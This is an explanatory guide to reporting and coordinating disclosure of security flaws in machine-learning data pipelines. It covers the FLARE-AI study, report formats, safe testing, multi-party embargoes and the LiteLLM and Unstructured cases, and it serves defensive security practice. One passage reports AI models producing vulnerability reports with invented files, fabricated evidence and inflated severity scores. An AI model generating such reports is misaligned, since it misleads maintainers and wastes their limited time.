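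Finders used to be able to report flaws in open-source machine-learning software to huntr, a third-party platform that paid both the finder and the maintainer who fixed the flaw. OODA Loop reported that huntr's users found severe vulnerabilities in tools such as MLflow and ClearML. Huntr, which Palo Alto Networks acquired in July 2025, stopped accepting reports about open-source projects on 30 June 2026 and locked existing reports on 31 July. It still accepts reports about model file formats, so a finder could report a new way of hiding code in a saved model, but not a parser bug like the one in docparse.

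Huntr is keeping its unfinished reports private and will not process them. Anyone who had a report in the queue should send it directly to the maintainers, because the flaw may still be unfixed. Security policies that name huntr as the contact are out of date.

Other organisations had trouble with bounty reports too. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects include Spark, Airflow and Parquet, no longer accepts reports through huntr. Its notice, *huntr.com discontinued*, describes a surge in reports and a collapse in their quality. The foundation asks finders to check their reports against the project's security model before using the official channel. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded both finding and fixing flaws in open-source infrastructure, paused new submissions on 27 March 2026, citing the growth of AI-assisted discovery.

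A coordinator is the last resort for an ordinary flaw in one project, but can be a good early choice in harder cases. CERT/CC's *What is Coordination?* recommends asking for help if a vendor stops responding, typically for about two weeks, if a flaw affects more vendors than one person could easily contact, or if the finder wants to remain anonymous. CERT/CC typically responds within 24 to 48 hours, according to its *Request Guidelines*. The finder gives up some control, because CERT/CC has the final say over coordination and what it publishes.

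CISA also coordinates cases. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, all reports to CISA must go through a new platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026. Older guides still direct finders to the previous portal, where a report may reach CERT/CC without CISA acting on it. The Record reported that CISA has a separate form for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Finders outside the United States can contact their national response team, such as JPCERT/CC in Japan.

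### The FLARE-AI study

Many people who find flaws in AI systems did not know these channels existed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Anthropic and Google run one each, and OpenAI runs two. Three more belong to CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The other five cover AI systems from any company: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, Mozilla's 0DIN and a reporting framework from the OECD.

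Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, bounty platforms and universities. The security researchers among them tried early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The study identifies five problems, including reporting channels that are hard to find and often have unclear rules. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

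Organisations also disagree about what people may report and how to classify it. Some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. The boundaries can be confusing even within one company. For example, Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three.

Organisations also collect very different amounts of information, from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's. More detail helps the recipient reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency, but a long form may discourage finders. A longer form isn't always more work, since MITRE requires only 15 of its 53 fields, while CISA requires at least 18 on a shorter form. Many forms also have no field for details that developers need, such as whether someone used a model through a website, an API or another company's product.

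The team found little evidence that AI developers share the vulnerability reports they receive with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect their systems too. People who find such a flaw therefore have to fill in several overlapping forms, or report it to one company and leave the others exposed.

The fifth problem is material that may be illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images. Someone who attaches such an image as evidence could be committing a crime, but only the AI Incident Database, of the 12, had guidance on this in its reporting process.

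Longpre and colleagues built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, to address these problems. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool blocks the report and directs the person to specialist authorities. The tool uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, then shows only the fields relevant to that type. Six fields are mandatory, and a finder with more information can complete up to 30.

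The finder can download the finished report without storing a copy on the tool's server. The file is in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other software can interpret it. The finder can also send the report to recipients chosen from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, the tool adds that model's developer to the list. It routes reports of security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC and reports of past harm to incident databases.

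The study provides stronger evidence that reporting is fragmented than that FLARE-AI will fix the problem. The team has not yet measured whether the tool produces more reports or faster repairs, and the organisations it consulted were mainly North American and European. The team also acknowledges a gap that matters for data pipelines, as it leaves flaws that spread through shared training data, fine-tuning or API dependencies to future work.

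In the docparse case, the researcher can name a library, but she has no way to know which models were trained on text it extracted. The automatic routing relies on the finder naming an affected AI system, so the tool would have no developers to add.

### Comparing four report formats

CERT/CC designed its form for software vulnerabilities in general. Open-source projects mostly accept free text, although GitHub's private form has separate fields for the package, the affected versions and the type of weakness. A typical report to an open-source project contains a summary, technical details, the impact and a proof of concept, which is a file or short program that demonstrates the flaw.

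AVID's format is specific to AI. Its *Base Classes* divides reports into four types by the strength of their quantitative evidence. An "issue" relies on one or a few samples and an "advisory" on several incidents. A "measurement" includes data and a metric, and it becomes a "detection" if the result crosses a threshold or a statistical test marks it as critical. In AVID's *auxiliary classes*, the affected item can be a dataset, a model or a whole system, which is useful for pipelines because most forms assume it is a product.

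AVID is a public database, so finders should use it to record a flaw after disclosure rather than to report one privately. Its scope has narrowed to general-purpose AI systems and the tools for building them, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*. The same update added 277 reports, including one on a flaw in DB-GPT of the same type as docparse's. It is less clear whether AVID would accept a report on a general PDF library.

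The table compares the four formats. The last four rows are the ones that matter most for a data pipeline.

| Information | CERT/CC form | Typical open-source report | AVID report | FLARE-AI report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is affected | Product and tested version | Package and affected versions | Names of datasets, models or systems, with developer and deployer | AI system and version |
| How to reproduce it | Description with a proof of concept if possible; one file of up to 10 MB | Steps and proof of concept | No separate field; references can link to code | Optional steps and evidence files |
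| Impact | What the attacker gains | Free text, often with a severity score | Categories of harm and severity | Harms, severity and who is affected |
| How the finder discovered it | Tools and techniques | Free text | Metric and detection method, if any | Discovery method |
| Who is reporting | Name or pseudonym, and email | Email address or account name | Credit for the discovery | Contact details, optional |
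| How untrusted data reaches the component | Partly, under conditions for an attack | Only if the finder adds it | No field | Partly, under the attacker's access |
| Dataset snapshot and hash | No field | No field | Dataset name only | No field |
| Stored data or models that may be affected | No field | No field | Yes, by name | AI systems, by name |
| Whether the flaw is already public | Yes | Only if the finder adds it | No separate field | Yes, optional |

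The report should describe how untrusted data reaches the vulnerable code, because this largely determines how serious the flaw is. A parser bug is urgent if the parser opens any PDF that a crawler finds, and much less so if only an administrator can supply the files. A library's maintainers may not know that people use it on crawled data, so the finder should tell them.

If the flaw involves a dataset, the report should identify the exact snapshot and give its hash, a short value computed from the data, which changes if anyone alters the data. A name such as "latest" may refer to different data a week later. Earlier proposals for AI reports do not solve this problem. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes 15 fields for a vulnerability record and a bill of materials covering the data's source,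 collection, preprocessing and labelling. These details would help an operator understand a dataset, but they could be the same for two copies even if an attacker had edited one.

The report should also list stored data and models that may be affected, even if the finder can only give the first vulnerable version and its release date. Operators can use that date to work out their exposure window, the time when their pipeline ran with the flaw and could have been attacked. The reporting form needs to accept "unknown" here. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that people outside a company often cannot tell whether its training data caused a problem.

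Finally, maintainers need to know whether the flaw is already public. If it is, they may have to publish a workaround immediately, before a complete fix is ready. Recipients described this information as critical, but Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT/CC's and Google's forms collected it. Coordinators also asked for a field listing who else knows about the flaw, which helps when a finder reports to several parties at once.

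### Testing without causing harm

A finder has to show that a flaw is real without doing what an attacker would do. This is fairly easy with an open-source library, because the finder can install it on an isolated machine and run it on files made for the test.

Finders might overlook the risk that a pipeline will collect their test files. If the docparse researcher put her test PDF on a public website, A's crawler could collect it that night, and docparse would then write her file onto A's machines. The same could happen at companies she has never heard of. She should keep the PDF off public sites, including open issue trackers and malware-scanning services that share uploads with their subscribers.

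Testing a hosted service requires more care because other people's data is on the same machines. The finder can open two accounts and check whether a file uploaded from one affects the other. CISA and its partners advise suppliers to limit exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm a flaw. They say a supplier may prohibit activities such as copying, editing or deleting data, and attacks that make a service unavailable.

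Someone who discovers that strangers can edit a published dataset should not prove it by changing the live version, because automated jobs may download the change before anyone can reverse it. A record of the permission settings is often enough proof. If it isn't, the finder can ask the owner to set up a test dataset with the same settings.

Crawled text and labelling queues can contain medical details, private messages and other personal data. A finder who sees such data should stop there, since one exposed record is enough to show that others may be exposed. The finder should keep no further copies and tell the operator what was visible and when. The finder should never copy child sexual abuse material or attach it to a report. Child safety experts advised Longpre and colleagues to direct such evidence to specialist authorities and keep it out of the report to the developer.

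Many disclosure policies contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. A supplier cannot give up other people's legal claims, however. In CISA's sample wording, the supplier promises only to make its authorisation known if a third party sues. Permission from ingestion service B may therefore not protect a finder who has read B's customers' documents from claims by those customers.

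### Too many reports

Longpre and colleagues wanted to make reporting easier because many flaws never reached the right people. By mid-2026, many recipients were receiving too many reports. At the CVE Program's July forum on AI-enabled discovery, some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. They also complained of duplicates, false positives and details that an AI model had invented. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, described reports citing files and functions that did not exist in the project.

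Duplicate reports can take up time even when the flaw is real. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom said that companies sometimes find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outside months later. In the forum's survey, researchers were generally positive about the effects of automation, while open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work. AI may have reduced the work of writing reports much more than the work of checking them.

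This evidence consists mostly of impressions. People who were struggling with reports had more reason to attend, and the organisers described their poll as a trial run. Most participants thought the proportion of useful reports had fallen, but some saw better proofs of concept than before, and a minority noticed no meaningful change. Still, the complaints match those from Node.js and Apache, which changed their rules for accepting reports as a result.

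Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation and Stig Palmquist, who spoke about the burden on maintainers, both advised people reporting vulnerabilities to include a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a suggested patch. Palmquist also asked for short reports with only the detail needed to understand and reproduce the problem, because long AI-generated text can make a real flaw harder to recognise.

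A proof of concept is probably the most useful part of a report, since a maintainer can run it instead of arguing about the description. But Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA noted that some AI-generated reports contain fabricated evidence, and wanted researchers to confirm findings before submitting them. A person should run the proof of concept on a clean installation and check that it does what the report claims.

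Williams warned that AI can identify a real vulnerability but still recommend a weak fix. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. An outsider patching an unfamiliar library may well do worse, because they know less about what else depends on the code. Finders should therefore offer a patch as a suggestion and include a test that fails without the patch.

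Galinkin said that AI models tend to overstate a vulnerability's severity when asked directly for a number. They may do better if they assess each CVSS attribute, such as whether an attacker needs to log in, separately against its definition.

Ayala's team is developing a tool called MINT to help maintainers with the first check. It looks for the files and functions that a report mentions, assesses the report's quality and severity in the context of the project, and writes a summary for a person to review. This could quickly catch reports that cite code that doesn't exist. It would probably be less reliable on a plausible bug whose consequences depend on how people use the software. Galinkin warned that automated triage can fail silently or be manipulated, so projects should be wary of letting it reject reports without human review.

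Some organisations now ask finders whether they used AI. VulnCheck, a security company that contacts suppliers on a finder's behalf, includes the question on its intake form. The answer may help a recipient decide what to check, but it is a poor reason to reject a report. Most reports sent through Apache's process already involve a language model in some way, and some of them describe real flaws.

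### The docparse report

The docparse repository has no SECURITY.md file, and the project has no website to host a security.txt. The maintainers have switched on GitHub's private reporting, so the researcher uses that to send them a one-page report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Crafted PDF overwrites files outside docparse's working folder |
| Affected versions | 2.0 to 2.6, the latest; 1.9 is not affected |
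| Type of weakness | CWE-22, path traversal |
| Summary | docparse unpacks PDF attachments using the names stored in the PDF, without checking them. A name that begins with "../" makes it write outside the working folder. |
| Impact | An attacker can overwrite any file that docparse has permission to write. If another program later runs that file, the attacker may gain control of the machine. |
| How untrusted data reaches the component | Through any PDF given to the normal text-extraction function, including crawled files and customer uploads. The attacker needs no account. |
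| Steps to reproduce | Install 2.6 in an empty container with no network access. Extract text from the attached test.pdf. A file named docparse-test.txt appears one level above the working folder. |
| Proof of concept | test.pdf, which writes one harmless text file. Its SHA-256 hash is in the attached note. Please keep the PDF off public sites. |
| Suggested fix | Work out each attachment's full path before writing it, and reject any path outside the working folder. Patch and test attached. |
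| Workaround | Run docparse under an account that can write only to its working folder. |
| Dataset snapshot and hash | None; the tests used no dataset. |
| Stored data or models that may be affected | Unknown. Users should consider all files that docparse could write to since they installed 2.0 or later. Version 2.0 came out fourteen months ago. |
| Known attacks | None known, but not ruled out |
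| Already public? | No |
| Who else knows | Nobody. Operator A's public documentation mentions docparse. |
| How found | Testing with malformed PDFs, without AI tools; reproduced by hand on a clean installation |
| Publication and contact | Intends to publish after a fix, on a date to be agreed. Email address attached; credit by name. |

She leaves out a severity score and doesn't claim that an attacker could take over A's scheduler, because the danger depends on what docparse can write to on each user's machines. If the maintainers haven't replied after about two weeks, she can send the same page to CERT/CC.

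## Coordinating operators and the makers of shared components

The docparse researcher has told the two people who can repair the library, but not most of the companies that run it. The maintainers may be unable to tell those companies, because they don't know who downloaded the library. This problem is common with shared components. For example, a parser may run inside a hosted conversion service that supplies text to an operator's pipeline, and the operator may sell the cleaned text to a company that trains models. The parser's maintainers may never have heard of the service. The company running the service knows its customers, but they don't know which parser it uses. The company that trains models knows only who sold it the data.

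The maintainers write the fix, the service installs it, the operator checks its stored text, and the buyer needs to know whether an attacker could have altered the data it trained on. A warning therefore has to reach all four. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of reports about AI flaws rarely pass them on, so the finder may have to tell each organisation separately.

### From one report to a coordinated case

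FIRST, an international association of security response teams, wrote its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) for cases that involve several organisations. The guidelines advise vendors to know which components they use and to build contacts with suppliers and customers before they need them. Together with CERT/CC's practice, they lead to roughly this procedure:

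1. Find the lowest component that someone can fix on its own. If a crafted file breaks a hosted service, the finder should test the parser inside it separately, then any decoding library inside the parser. A fix in the library can protect everything built on it, while a fix in the service leaves the library's other users exposed.
2. Tell that component's maintainer first. The maintainer can confirm the cause and may know of other users. If the project is abandoned, its main users may have to agree on a patch among themselves. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where it may be unclear who should even assign a CVE ID.
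3. List the affected downstream parties. Public dependency lists, documentation and old bug reports will reveal some of them. The list should include people who only receive the data, since they have nothing to patch but may have datasets to check.
4. Decide who will hear before publication, and get their agreement to the embargo before sending any details.
5. Agree one date and time for the fix and the advisories. A party that publishes early reveals the flaw in everyone else's systems. The parties should also decide in advance what they will do if the details leak.
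6. Name one lead, ideally as soon as a third organisation joins. The lead records who knows what, chases replies and proposes a new date if the plan fails. A maintainer, the finder or a coordinator can do this.

The lead matters more as more parties join the case. If everyone writes to everyone else, five parties have ten lines of communication and twenty have 190. CERT/CC can relay messages between the parties or bring the vendors into one shared case on its online platform. A shared case reduces repetition and lets vendors compare fixes, but it gives each vendor more information that it could leak.

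### Keeping track with Vultron

Even a good lead can lose track of a case when one company has a fix and another has not yet opened the email reporting the vulnerability. Allen Householder's *Designing Vultron* (2022) sets out Vultron, a CERT/CC protocol that records such differences by describing a case with three sets of states.

The first set tracks the report separately for each participant. A participant receives the report, judges it valid or invalid, accepts or defers the work, and eventually closes the report. The second set tracks the embargo, which the participants share. They may have no embargo, or one that is proposed, active, active but under revision, or ended.

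The third set records six facts about the vulnerability, each with a letter. A capital means that the event has happened:

- V: the vendor knows about the flaw.
- F: a fix is ready.
- D: users have deployed the fix.
- P: the public knows.
- X: an exploit is public.
- A: someone has observed attacks.

A vendor must know about a flaw before it can prepare a fix, and the fix must exist before anyone can deploy it. The first three letters can therefore have only four combinations: vfd, Vfd, VFd and VFD. The other three, P, X and A, can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations, so Vultron has 32 possible case states. Each vendor has its own V, F and D, but P, X and A are the same for everyone.

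Suppose the docparse maintainers have finished a patch and hosted service B is still testing it, so the maintainers' state is VFdpxa and B's is Vfdpxa. Both have accepted the report, and the embargo is active. Then a stranger posts a working malicious PDF on a forum. P and X become true for both parties, and under Vultron the embargo should end even though B isn't ready. The maintainers should publish their patch immediately, and B may have to stop accepting PDFs until it can install the patch.

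CERT/CC designed Vultron so that different organisations' software could exchange this information automatically. A small project can get much of the benefit from a shared table with a row for each party.

### Who should hear first

Telling large operators about a vulnerability before announcing it publicly can protect many people quickly. A hosted service may convert documents for thousands of customers, none of whom can patch it. A few days' warning lets the operator fix the vulnerability before most attackers learn of it. Large operators can also test a fix on far more varied files than a volunteer has.

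AI has strengthened the argument for early notice. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attackers will use AI models to check each new release of its software for the vulnerabilities it fixes. If they do, attacks start when the patch comes out, before users who wait for the advisory have installed it.

The main argument against early notice is that every additional recipient could leak the details. In January 2018 the companies handling Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in modern processors, had to publish about six days early because outsiders were working out the problem, partly from public changes to Linux. Early notice also favours organisations with the right contacts. When Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was announced in 2014, Cloudflare had already protected its servers, but Yahoo was still vulnerable. A university lab or a small labelling firm is even less likely to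 know someone at the project, though it may run the same parser on the same kind of files.

Maintainers differ on whom they tell about a flaw before it is public. OpenSSL publicly announces the date and severity of a coming security release, but gives the details early mainly to makers of operating systems. It warns that a longer list makes a leak more likely, and forbids recipients from advertising their early access. The Xen Project, whose software lets cloud companies run several customers' systems on one machine, accepts any genuine public hosting provider and publishes the names on its list. This is fairer to small companies, but more people learn about flaws early. Recipients can also reveal that a flaw exists by acting on the early notice. In September 2014, Amazon restarted up to a tenth of its cloud servers before Xen published a flaw, and customers could tell that something serious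 was coming.

LiteLLM used a stricter form of early notice in October 2026, after fixing a critical flaw that let an attacker without a login become an administrator and, in some configurations, run code on the machine. On 6 October it put the patched versions in a private registry, a download server that requires credentials, and tried to notify every enterprise customer. It released the patch and the advisory to the public on 27 October.

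The company judged the trial a success, but staff had to build, test and publish every release twice, and for three weeks the release engineers spent most of their time adapting fixes to older versions. Reaching customers was harder than building the registry. LiteLLM struggled to make sure that each customer knew about the fix and had installed it, which extended the embargo by a week.

This case was also easy in one respect, because the flaw affected only installations with an enterprise licence, so no users of the free version were left exposed while paying customers patched. LiteLLM has since made a private registry permanent and plans to send its most severe fixes there first. If a flaw fixed this way also affects the free version, its users will have to wait without knowing they are at risk. The company said in October that it was considering how to include free users.

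The trial also coincided with a break-in. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), an attacker obtained a token that month which gave control over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The attacker used it to distribute malware on 21 October, during the embargo. An attacker with that much access might also be able to read unreleased fixes, so storing them makes a project a more attractive target.

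For a data pipeline, early notice is easiest to justify when a service's customers cannot protect themselves, and harder to justify when the operator could install a public patch the same day. Maintainers should write down who qualifies so that organisations without a personal contact can apply.

### The Unstructured case

Unstructured extracts text from documents so that AI systems can search or process it. The company behind it offers an open-source library and hosted services. The library's maintainer published the patch for a flaw but gave selected customers more time.

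*DESTRUCTURED* (Attias, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Cyera found in how the library reads Outlook email files. Like docparse, the library saved attachments under their original names without checking those names, so an attacker could write files elsewhere on the machine. An attacker could gain lasting access by writing to the file that lists who may log in remotely. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

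| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Cyera reports the flaw |
| 6 November | Unstructured acknowledges the report |
| 7 November | Unstructured releases the patched version, 0.18.18 |
| 1 December | Unstructured says it has fixed its hosted service, and is holding back the CVE record while enterprise customers update their own installations |
| 29 December | Unstructured says large customers are still upgrading |
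| 1 February 2026 | Cyera says it will publish on 8 February, citing the risk to other users |
| 3 February | Unstructured publishes the CVE details |
| 12 February | Cyera publishes its technical account |

Unstructured fixed the flaw quickly, nine days after the report, but the patch was public for 88 days before the CVE record was published. During that time, anyone could find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, so it was not really secret after 7 November. Users who relied on CVE records to decide what to update got no alert. The delay may have helped large customers that upgrade slowly, but it put everyone else at a disadvantage.

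There is no evidence that the delay led to attacks. MITRE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026) includes a CISA assessment, dated the day after publication, that lists no known exploitation. According to the same assessment, attackers could automate an attack, so the delay was still a considerable risk.

Unstructured could not have contacted everyone who needed the patch. Attias reports more than four million downloads a month, and many people use the library only because other software depends on it. The application Open WebUI uses it to process documents, and the programming frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex have functions that call it. On GitHub, about 10,000 files use Unstructured directly and about 100,000 use LangChain's collection of document loaders. The second number overstates the exposure because many of those loaders never call Unstructured, but nobody can easily tell which programs use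 the ones that do.

### Finding out who is affected

An operator should be able to answer that question with a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. An operator that has one for each system can search them all for Unstructured, including copies that another package installed. Newer formats can also list the datasets and models a system uses.

But a vulnerable component does not always make a product vulnerable. A program may include Unstructured and never open an email file. A supplier can publish a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement to report whether a product is "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation" for a given vulnerability. Under CISA's minimum requirements for VEX, a "not affected" status must come with a reason, for example that the faulty code is absent or that an attacker cannot reach it. A supplier that reports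 "affected" should tell users what to do.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on a malicious release of Mistral AI's Python package gives the same information as a VEX statement, but in ordinary prose. LiteLLM told users that it was not affected because it calls Mistral's service directly and does not install or import the package. This reason is useful because a customer can check it. If the statement were also published in VEX form, a scanner could read it and remove the false alarm.

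All of this depends on matching the name in a vulnerability record with the name in a bill of materials. MITRE's record gives the vendor of the Unstructured library as "Unstructured-IO". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the vendor as "unstructured". A tool that requires an exact match may find the product in one database and miss it in the other. A looser search produces false alarms, especially when the product's name is an ordinary adjective like "unstructured".

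Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE Program's forum that because of inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers, people have to match products by hand and customers are left unsure whether they are affected. She recommended putting package URLs in bills of materials. A package URL identifies a component by its source and name. For example, Unstructured on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, is "pkg:pypi/unstructured". Two organisations that follow the format should arrive at the same identifier.

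Operators can't use package URLs to find code that someone has pasted into another program, as labelling firm C did with docparse. Package URLs also don't help customers of a hosted service whose provider refuses to list its components. Operators also have to check what a database covers. Debian's *CVE-2025-64712* marks the Unstructured flaw "NOT-FOR-US" because the Linux distribution does not supply the library. An operator that installed Unstructured from PyPI on a Debian machine would still be vulnerable.

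### LiteLLM, Mercor and its customers

The first compromise of LiteLLM, in March 2026, required coordination along a longer chain of organizations. One user of this software component was a company that supplies training data, and that company's customers included some of the largest AI developers. The attack was already under way when people discovered it, so there was no embargo to negotiate, and each organization needed to warn the next immediately.

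On 24 March, someone uploaded two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says initial evidence pointed to a direct upload that bypassed the project's build system, which differs from the account in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. LiteLLM believed the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its release process.

LiteLLM's notice named the two malicious versions, explained which kinds of installation were safe, and warned that another package could have installed LiteLLM without the user's knowledge. It told affected users to replace every credential on the machine, and included scripts from the community for finding those versions in build logs.

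The reported times were less reliable. LiteLLM said PyPI had quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital (2026) put the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the upload at 10:39. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check. But the scripts in its notice searched only up to 12:44 by default, so a user who changed the date but not the hours could have missed an infected job. When accounts of an exposure window differ, operators should search the longest reported window.

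Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers and reports that it had confirmed a breach by 2 April. The Record reported that Mercor had hired outside investigators and that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of its data. According to TechInformed, Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed or misused customer or contractor data.

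Mercor's customers needed to know which of their projects the attackers could have seen, and whether the attackers could have changed any data as well as copied it. Public statements cannot show what Mercor told them privately. But The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. One concern was that the breach had exposed how the companies trained their models. A class action followed over the effects on more than 40,000 people.

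Mercor was one of many victims. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Five months after the attack, people were still working out whom to warn.

The October attack on LiteLLM showed how quickly notices must pass from one organization to the next. A malicious release stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin reported that the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. A data supplier that waits for a full investigation before warning its customers will be much too late to stop attackers from using stolen credentials. It should send a short notice first, even if it can only say which systems it is checking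 and which shared credentials to replace.

In another case, notice passed from a supplier to its customers and then to one customer's users. Fireworks, which runs AI systems for other businesses, said it had notified all the customers affected by two break-ins in October 2026. One of those customers, the workspace company Notion, then published a notice for its own users (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

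### CISA's playbook

In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* from its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other agencies, to encourage this kind of sharing. The playbook asks AI developers, providers and users to report incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. Its checklists cover how the reporter detected the problem, which AI systems it affects, technical signs of the attack, the likely impact, and any mitigations. The playbook also asks senders to mark how widely CISA may share the information. CISA can then combine reports and warn others, which could help an operator that has found an attack but doesn't know who else uses the same component.

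Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies still use the playbook, because the sharing is voluntary and mostly private. Parts of it may be out of date, since it predates CISA's move to a new reporting platform in November 2026 and relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information. Congress let that law lapse in September 2025, then restored it temporarily. An organisation should confirm the current contact and legal protection with CISA before sending anything sensitive.

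### The parties in the docparse case

docparse itself is the lowest component that someone can fix, so the researcher was right to start with its maintainers. They have little spare time, and she offers to lead the coordination while they keep control of the release. She tells them about operator A. One of the maintainers remembers a bug report from an engineer at hosted service B. Nobody thinks of labelling firm C, whose own staff may have forgotten that their tool contains docparse.

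The maintainers decide to give early notice to any organisation that runs docparse on strangers' files, has a security contact and agrees to the embargo. A and B both qualify. The maintainers will publish the rule with the advisory so others can apply next time.

| Party | Who tells it, and when | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| docparse's maintainers | The researcher, first | Write the fix and publish the advisory |
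| Operator A | The researcher, before publication | Stop docparse from writing to the scheduler's folder, then install the fix |
| Hosted service B | The maintainers, before publication | Patch its servers and prepare a notice to customers |
| Labelling firm C | Nobody directly; it has to find the public advisory | Search its code for docparse and patch the copy by hand |
| B's customers | B, on the agreed date | Find the documents that B converted during the exposure window |
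| C's clients | C, once it finds its copy | Ask which of their files went through the tool |
| Anyone who receives A's corpus | A, on the agreed date, with an update after its investigation | Record which version they have and wait for A's findings |

B can protect its servers during the embargo because its customers won't see the change. It should not warn customers early, since notifying all of them would effectively make the vulnerability public. On the agreed date, it can issue a VEX statement that marks its service "fixed", but it also needs to tell customers in plain language that their older documents may need checking.

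Company C is the hardest to reach, because a search by package name won't find its pasted copy of the code. The advisory should therefore include the faulty function's name and a distinctive line from it, so that a company with a pasted copy can find it with a text search.

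## Setting deadlines and meeting legal reporting duties

The docparse maintainers, operator A and hosted service B have agreed to keep the flaw private but have not yet agreed for how long. Finders normally set a deadline, a date by which they will publish even if no fix exists. Without one, a provider can postpone publication indefinitely. If the deadline is too short, attackers get the details before anyone can install a fix. Each organisation that reports flaws chooses its own deadline, and two of the most active finders announced shorter ones within three days of each other in November 2026.

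### The main deadlines in late 2026

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the coordinator CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the affected vendors have a patch. In its guidance for vendors, however, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them, so a vendor should ask which date applies. CERT/CC has no fixed extension, but it negotiates and allows more time for hard changes such as revising a technical standard. If attackers are already using the flaw, it will probably publish sooner, but it doesn't specify how soon.

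Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, changed its policy on 13 November. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls the new rule "Full 90". The team publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not it has been fixed. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero will publish earlier if the vendor asks, and may do so if someone else has already made the details public. It no longer offers routine extensions, although it still expects to make rare exceptions like the one for Spectre and Meltdown.

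Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the new rule replaced, gave vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it before the details came out. A vendor that needed more time could ask for another 14 days. The new rule brings publication forward only for vendors that take more than 60 days to patch. If a vendor released a patch on day 10, Project Zero used to publish the details on day 40, and it will now wait until day 90.

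For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Project Zero follows Google's general policy, which gives vendors seven days. Google accepts that some vendors cannot produce a patch that quickly, but expects them to be able to publish advice, such as switching off a service or restricting access to it. If the vendor has published neither a patch nor an advisory after seven days, Google supports researchers who release the details.

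Anthropic uses its AI models to find flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a disclosure target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes first. These periods apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the previous 90-day deadline. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For an exploited flaw, the target is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details.

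OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) contains no fixed deadline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the provider's consent, but it may publish without consent if it has credible evidence of attacks, if it cannot reach the provider, or if the provider has not acted diligently enough. This flexibility suits a volunteer maintainer who needs more time, but the maintainer cannot tell from the policy how long OpenAI will wait.

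| Finder or coordinator | Clock starts | Normal length | Extensions | If attackers already exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Initial report, or first contact attempt in its guidance for vendors | 45 days | Negotiable, mainly for hard changes | Probably sooner; no set period |
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None, apart from rare exceptions | 7 days |
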